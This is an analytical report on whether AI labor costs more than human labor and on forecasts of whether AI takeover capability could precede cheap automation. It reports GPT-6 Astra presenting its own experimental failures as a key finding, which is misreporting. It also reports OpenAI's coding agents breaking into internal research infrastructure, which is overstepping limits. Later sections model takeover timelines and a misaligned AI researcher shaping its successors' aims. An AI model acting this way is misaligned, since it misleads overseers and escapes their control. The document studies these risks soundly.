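In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that compute for his team cost far more than its employees did, Fortune (2026) reported. He could have meant the team's total compute bill or the cost of getting one worker's output from AI, as PC Gamer noted in *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already*. He probably meant the total bill, because he runs a research group that needs chips to train models and run experiments, which would be expensive even if AI did none of the group's work. The group also wanted more chips than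 it had, according to Goldman (2026) in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*.

Uber's case is closer to ordinary office work. The company spent its entire 2026 AI budget in a few months, mostly on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to Bratton's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Later reports say the money ran out after four months, which would mean Uber was spending at about three times the planned rate.

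That is a lot more than Uber expected, but much less than it pays its engineers. CloudEagle's *Uber Burned Through Its 2026 AI Budget in Four Months* (2026) puts the cost at $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer. An engineer on $120 an hour costs about $20,000 a month, so the AI adds 2.5% to 10%. Orosa reports in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* that Uber has roughly 5,000 engineers and spent $3.4 billion on research and development in 2025. If every engineer had used $2,000 a month, the annual bill would have been $120 million, or less than 4% of that research and development spending. CloudEagle is a software vendor and both articles are secondhand, but the monthly figures would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for Uber's AI to cost as much as its engineers.

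Some of the spending was probably wasteful. Uber ranked teams on a leaderboard by how much they used AI tools, which rewarded teams for using tokens even when the results weren't useful. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was still very hard to connect heavier use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers (Fortune, 2026). Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee on each coding tool, and by August it had reduced its cost per token (Fortune, 2026).

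OpenAI is the clearest case of AI costing more than the person who uses it. Its heaviest users of AI agents go through more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). That is about seven times the $960 an engineer would earn in an eight-hour day at $120 an hour. OpenAI's real cost is probably lower, since Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the researchers' usage at the prices outside developers pay. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

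This pattern fits Restrepo's calculation that scarce computing should go to research first, and it means that AI agents already work with large budgets inside the companies that build them. In July 2026, The News International reports, OpenAI's coding agents broke into the company's internal research infrastructure, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. The agents didn't need to raise money to do this, although it was a security failure and not a takeover attempt.

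AI developers' total bills are larger still, though they don't show the cost of a single task. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Developers use most of their compute to train models and serve customers, rather than to do their own employees' work. For 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them, so about 60% went on training. Customers used and paid for most of the rest. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure.

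### How cheap tasks add up to a large bill

Suppose a data analyst costs a firm $500 a day and writes five reports a day, or $100 a report. An AI model can draft a similar report for $10. At that price, managers ask for 60 reports a day, and checking them at eight minutes each fills the analyst's eight-hour day.

| | Reports a day | AI bill | Analyst's pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
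| AI replaces the analyst | 5 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| AI drafts, analyst checks | 60 | $600 | $500 | $1,100 |

In the last row, the firm spends more on AI than on the analyst, although the cost ratio for drafting a report is still 0.1. Having people write all 60 reports would have cost $6,000. Whether the firm spent its $1,100 well depends on whether anyone needed the other 55 reports. A firm with a leaderboard for AI use might never learn whether they were needed.

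With r for the cost ratio and v for the amount of work the AI does, as a multiple of what one person would have done, the AI bill exceeds that person's pay when

r × v > 1

At a ratio of 0.1, this takes more than ten times one person's output. At Woodruff's 3%, it takes more than 33 times.

Woodruff's 3% probably doesn't apply to everything OpenAI's heaviest users do. If it did, the $7,000 of tokens that one researcher uses in a day would buy $233,000 worth of human work, which is what 243 engineers do in a day. Much of the money probably pays for failed runs, repeated attempts and experiments that nobody would have hired a person to do. The 3% leaves out failed runs, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost for everything a company buys could be several times higher and still be below 1.

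The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to Johnston, Holtz and colleagues in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Even if the price per token had fallen tenfold in those seven months, that researcher's bill would have grown more than fivefold. Across the industry, compute is getting cheaper but total spending is rising because usage is growing faster than prices are falling, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

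The analyst in the example keeps the job and the firm spends more on AI, but the extra output can still reduce demand for labor. If the firm had been about to hire a second analyst, it may now decide not to.

### When the work isn't good enough

Some work stays with people even though AI would do it for very little money. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They came closest when analyzing a data center, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

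A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI saves 82% of the work, because somebody has to find out which parts are wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted the write-up would have been misled, and catching the error requires checking how the experiment was set up. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every October task if a person had submitted it.

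Price was probably not the obstacle. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 a task on the Artificial Analysis index, which is a different set of tasks. Ten times that amount, about $265, would pay for a little over two hours of an expert's time at $120 an hour. The October tasks, as Stewart lists them, included drafting short research articles, which usually takes a person longer than that.

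Heavy spending can sometimes improve quality, as it did with HAWK, and the quality problem is then really a price problem. This might be true of some of Epoch AI's tasks, because a model that relies on its first attempt could be told to make twenty. But the best attempt then has to be chosen, and Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A person could choose instead, but having them read all twenty would cost much more than the tokens.

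Results are similar for freelance work, which covers a wider range of jobs. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. Even if Fable 5 had been free, clients who insisted on professional quality would still have needed people for about 84% of the projects. Later models are better, and the success rate is rising fast enough that this share could be much lower in a year.

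Epoch AI already partly automates one of its own tasks, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. This became possible once a model could do the task properly, without needing prices to fall.

### Layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The bank also estimates that data center-related construction employment is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI spending may have created more jobs than these layoffs removed, though for different people.

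The count depends on the reasons companies give for layoffs. An employer whose sales are falling may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI before the AI can do their work. When Meta announced plans to lay off about 8,000 people in 2026, it said in a memo that the cuts would help offset its other investments, according to Fortune. If those investments are mostly in AI, the workers lost their jobs because AI is expensive rather than because it could do their work for less money.

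Layoff counts also miss people whom firms would have hired but didn't. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers not hiring, and the report suggests AI as a possible cause.

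But the 1.5 million is a gap from a trend line, so it includes the effect of anything that slowed white-collar hiring after the pandemic, such as higher interest rates and overhiring in 2021. Even for the jobs that AI did remove, it is unclear whether employers acted because AI became cheaper or because it became better, since both happened at once. A cleaner test would look at hiring after a release that cuts the price without changing the quality. GPT-6.2 Sol is roughly that kind of release, since it matches GPT-6 Astra at a much lower price. If firms that already used Astra hired fewer people after Sol came out than before, the lower price would be the likely reason.

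### How fast organizations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a widening gap between its performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that need judgment.

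Uber's experience partly supports them. According to CloudEagle, 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools every month and AI generated 70% of the code they committed, yet Macdonald couldn't connect this with better products. Uber took months to buy the tools and seems to be taking longer to decide what to build with the extra code and who should check it.

Epoch AI's tests suggest otherwise. Its staff know a great deal about AI, wanted to see how much of their work it could do, and handed over the chart-making step when a model was ready. They kept the other tasks because AI didn't do them well enough. If organizations were already the main obstacle everywhere, AI would be able to do many jobs well and cheaply from end to end while employers carried on as before. Some such jobs probably exist, especially in large firms with old software, but the Remote Labor Index suggests that in mid-2026 they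 were a minority even of self-contained freelance projects. Kapoor and colleagues' argument may become more important later, when AI can do most work well enough and firms still have to reorganize.

If companies reorganize slowly around AI, a takeover has more time to happen before AI displaces workers, even if AI is cheap. This doesn't apply if the takeover depends on the reorganization, as in Karnofsky's main scenario, where companies first put AI in charge of factories and vehicles.

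### What would change if AI were free

If inference were free, Uber could drop its monthly cap and OpenAI's researchers would run more experiments, so both companies would get more output from their existing staff. Epoch AI would still have to redo the tasks its models failed, and the wholesaler with 20,000 invoices would still keep its clerk because of setup and checking costs.

Free inference would matter most for work that needs the best model but isn't worth much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. At O'Shei's figure of $26.54 a task, it would cost almost nine times as much as the clerk's $3 for entering an invoice. But the clerk's work doesn't need Fable 5.2, because a cheaper model can read an invoice for 5 cents. Running costs could hold back much displacement only if a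 lot of low-paid computer work needed the most expensive models to be done well, and nobody has shown that this is the case.

So the price of inference probably explains only a small part of why AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. The quality of AI's work and the cost of checking it for errors explain more. This could change with the next few generations of models. If the first AI to meet Epoch AI's standard could do so only by spending $1,000 on reasoning for each hour of a researcher's work, price would replace quality as the main obstacle.

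## Scenario models and forecasts of which comes first

Most published forecasts of human-level AI give dates for AI that is already cheap, so they can't show whether there will be a few years before then when AI is very capable but more expensive than people.

### Prices inside the milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It called this ability "high-level machine intelligence". The definition included cost because machines that did everything more cost-effectively than people would have profound social consequences.

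AI Impacts, a research group, used the same definition in its 2023 survey and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 1,714 combined answers gave a 10% chance of AI meeting the definition by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

AI that did every task superbly at ten times a human wage would not meet the survey's definition. In the notation used earlier, the survey asked about J + L for every task, including the last one to be automated, which might be plumbing. Those tasks also include breaking into computers, running election campaigns and planning military operations. An AI that met the definition could probably attempt a takeover, so K should come before the date forecast in the survey, but the answers don't show how long before.

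The same survey gave a median of 2116 under a definition based on whole occupations instead of tasks. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given likelihood. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats this second effect as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about these forecasts.

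Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model estimates the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and would take a firm less than a year of engineering and reorganization. Because both thresholds require profitability, the interval doesn't measure how long AI was capable but too expensive. The model does, however, let a developer make up for too little training, up to a limit, by using more computation at run time, so AI could become capable of a task while it is still expensive to run.

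*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The milestones behind the scenario have strict cost conditions. For an AI to count as a "superhuman coder" in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

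In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) apply the same condition to a "superhuman AI researcher", which also has to choose good experiments. They assume a company with 10 million H100-equivalents that uses 5% of them, or 500,000 chips, to run the equivalent of 50,000 agents at 30 times the speed of the best humans. Those chips produce 1.5 million hours of top-level research every hour. At the $1.64 an hour calculated earlier for a $30,000 chip, each hour of research costs about 55 cents. A system that did the same work for $1,000 an hour would be a historic achievement, but it would be far too expensive to meet this milestone.

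Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how long AI would take to close a "cost and speed" gap. Lifland's median is 6.9 months and Jurkovic's is 6 months, at the 2024 pace of progress, while two professional forecasters gave a combined 13.5 months. The milestone before this gap already requires AI to work at human cost and speed, so the estimates cover the fall from human cost to a small fraction of it, but not any earlier fall from $10,000 an hour to human cost. Lifland and Jurkovic had a reason to start at human cost, since AI was already about 30 times cheaper than people on METR's typical software task.

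The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since changed its approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Expensive AI can meet this definition. Suppose a company would spend 5% of a $50 billion compute budget to replace 1,000 engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year. It could pay $1,250 for AI to replace each hour of their work, about ten times the $120 that an engineer costs.

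| Milestone | Price condition | Could AI at ten times a human wage count? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Cheaper than people at every task | No |
| Readily automated task | Profitable to automate | Only if it is much faster or better than a person |
| Superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents as engineers, on 5% of compute | No |
| Automated Coder | Worth more to the company than its engineers | Yes, if the company can afford enough of it |

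### AI research as the first use for expensive AI

An AI company is the most likely buyer of AI labor that costs more than people. If it spends $50 billion a year on compute, a discovery that saves 1% of that is worth $500 million a year. If the discovery took 10,000 hours of AI work at $10,000 an hour, it would cost $100 million and pay for itself in about ten weeks. Human researchers would be far cheaper by the hour, but the company may not be able to hire enough good ones or wait for them.

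Some of the discoveries would make models cheaper to run, which shortens L. Others would make models more capable, which brings J and K closer. The company could then use the improved models to look for further improvements.

The cycle would probably start slowly if the AI were very expensive. Running a hundred copies around the clock at $10,000 an hour each would use about $8.8 billion of computing a year, or 18% of the company's budget. The same chips could run experiments instead, and at that price another AI researcher would often be worth less than the experiments it displaced.

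AI could change the order of events by taking over research. In the earlier example, AI labor begins at 200 times the human price and gets 13 times cheaper each year. Suppose takeover skills would ordinarily arrive three years after general work skills, but AI takes over much of the research on the day it gains general work skills. In one case, research on cost and research on capability both go five times faster. In the other, only capability research speeds up, because the company puts all its AI researchers on it.

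| | AI labor reaches the human price after | Takeover skills arrive after | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 25 months | 36 months | Profitable automation, by 11 months |
| Both five times faster | 5 months | 7 months | Profitable automation, by 2 months |
| Only capability five times faster | 25 months | 7 months | Takeover capability, by 18 months |

As before, an equal speedup doesn't change the order, but an unequal one easily can. If AI research makes costs fall a times faster and capability grow b times faster, takeover capability comes first when

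L / a > D / b

D is the ordinary delay between general work skills and takeover skills. With these numbers, capability progress has to speed up only about 45% more than the fall in costs does.

The equal speedup is closer to how AI software usually improves. A better algorithm lets a developer run an equally good model for less money or train a better one for the same money. Neither date would move by the full factor of five, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of AI progress comes from more training compute, which AI researchers can't speed up so quickly. Prices also depend on hardware and competition.

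With an equal speedup, a small delay in selling the new models could also reverse the order. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that when the first superhuman coder arrives, companies' internal models will be between one week and six months ahead of the ones they sell. If the company kept its cheaper models to itself for three months, employers could not profitably automate until month eight, a month after takeover skills existed inside the company.

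### When experiments run short of chips

The fivefold speedup is Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for superhuman coders. They guess that such coders would write code about 100 times faster than a company's engineers do now. Researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run, so most of the gain would come from using the chips better. A company could give nearly all its chips to the most promising project, because the code for the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this alone would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. AI could also find bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early.

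They use a different calculation for superhuman AI researchers. They guess from informal polls that researchers at leading companies would work at 40% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers who thought 30 times faster would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. Extending the poll results to that level gives 22% of normal progress per hour of thought, so overall progress would be about 7 times as fast as normal (30 × 0.22). Adding more copies, all as good as the best human researcher, raises the estimate to about 25 times.

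Skeptics think a shortage of chips would be much more limiting. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes their argument that AI would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the extra chips to get smarter again, in a process that takes decades. If the skeptics are right, automation has to come first, because AI can't become powerful enough to take over until it has transformed much of the economy. A takeover before mass automation is therefore much easier to imagine if AI can improve itself on the chips one company already has.

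METR reported in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI was the main cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that growth in training compute had not sped up, which counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck. This evidence doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a compute shortage would limit progress to several times today's pace.

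### The AI Futures Project's November update

The METR report led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They now describe this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers working without humans over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they call "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

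Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate of today's speedup. But before the report, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026. They don't know exactly why the model was wrong, so its new dates deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

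An AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably also be better at hacking, persuasion and strategy. If it arrived within six months of the first AI able to do most office work, D would be at most six months. With prices falling 13-fold a year, takeover capability would then come first if AI labor started at more than about 3.6 times the human price, compared with 2,200 times for a three-year delay. But the AI research that shortened the delay would probably also make prices fall faster. If they fell five times faster on a logarithmic scale, as in the equal-speedup example, the threshold would rise to about 600 times the human price.

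The update also suggests a way for takeover capability to come first even if AI labor is cheap from the start. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI would be extremely dangerous. Such a system might shape the aims of the models it trains even if it could not run a payroll department or persuade military officers. K might then come before J, making D negative. The reason would be that the AI gained research skills before most others, not that it was expensive to run.

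In one of the few forecasts about takeover itself, Christiano put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year at closer to 10% than 1% (Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. World output would almost certainly not have doubled over a four-year period by then, so in those cases the economic change he once expected to come first would not. He is concerned because of how fast AI might improve, and he didn't tie the forecast to AI costing more than people.

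### Forecasters who expect slower or broader change

Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, that labor adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better models. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The other two seem only a little stronger, and he thinks the evidence could still go either way.

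Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off a large acceleration on a fixed supply of chips within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies more confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). On that schedule, even a capability that started at 200 times the human price would have several years to become cheap before AI could do everything. High running costs would then matter only if takeover skills came unusually early.

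In ronbodkin's (2026) model in *AI Takeoff*, the arrival date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at judging whether a small experiment's result measures anything useful. Those judgments are hard to check. Companies can train AI to judge whether the result will hold at larger scale, because they can run the larger experiment and check. In the main version of the model, AI improves at the first skill only a sixth as fast as at the second, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at both equally fast, it arrives in June 2027.

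Takeover skills such as winning over officials are also hard to check, so they might lag too. The same post cites Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, AI can get most of the data it needs for superintelligence only by working throughout the economy. That would make automation more likely to come first, at least for takeover plans that depend on understanding institutions. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect human and organizational change to set the pace, although slow adoption alone would give a takeover more time to happen before automation.

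In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He also lists separate timelines for AI gaining a capability, AI affecting the physical world, people losing the ability to change course, and AI visibly taking charge. A forecast with a single date for "superintelligence" omits the gaps between these events, and the order of takeover and automation depends on those gaps.

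### Track records and unasked questions

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take early dates for capable AI seriously, but the comparison doesn't test anyone's judgment about takeover or whether it would come before automation.

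The AI Futures Project has moved its own forecast dates both earlier and later. When AI 2027 came out, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that, by February 2026, progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July update raised that to about 75%. By November, the team calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change of opinion in nine months makes it hard to rely on an estimated gap of six months between two milestones.

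The models also contain a lot of guesswork. Lifland and Jurkovic write that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They also later found a coding error that had moved one median by about nine months. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, as with the fivefold speedup above, so it can't establish that general work skills and takeover skills will arrive six months apart, or that the first system will cost 200 times as much as a person.

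Few forecasters have published a view on whether AI will be able to take over before it becomes cheaper than people. A survey could ask for the year in which AI will first be able to seize control, whatever the cost, and the year in which it will be able to do most office work for less than people earn. It should also ask what an hour of that work will cost when AI can first do it, because two respondents might both expect takeover capability in 2029 and cheap office work in 2030 for different reasons. One might expect AI to be able to do the work in 2027, but at 2,000 times the human price, while the other might expect it to be unable to do the work until 2030 and to be cheap from the start.
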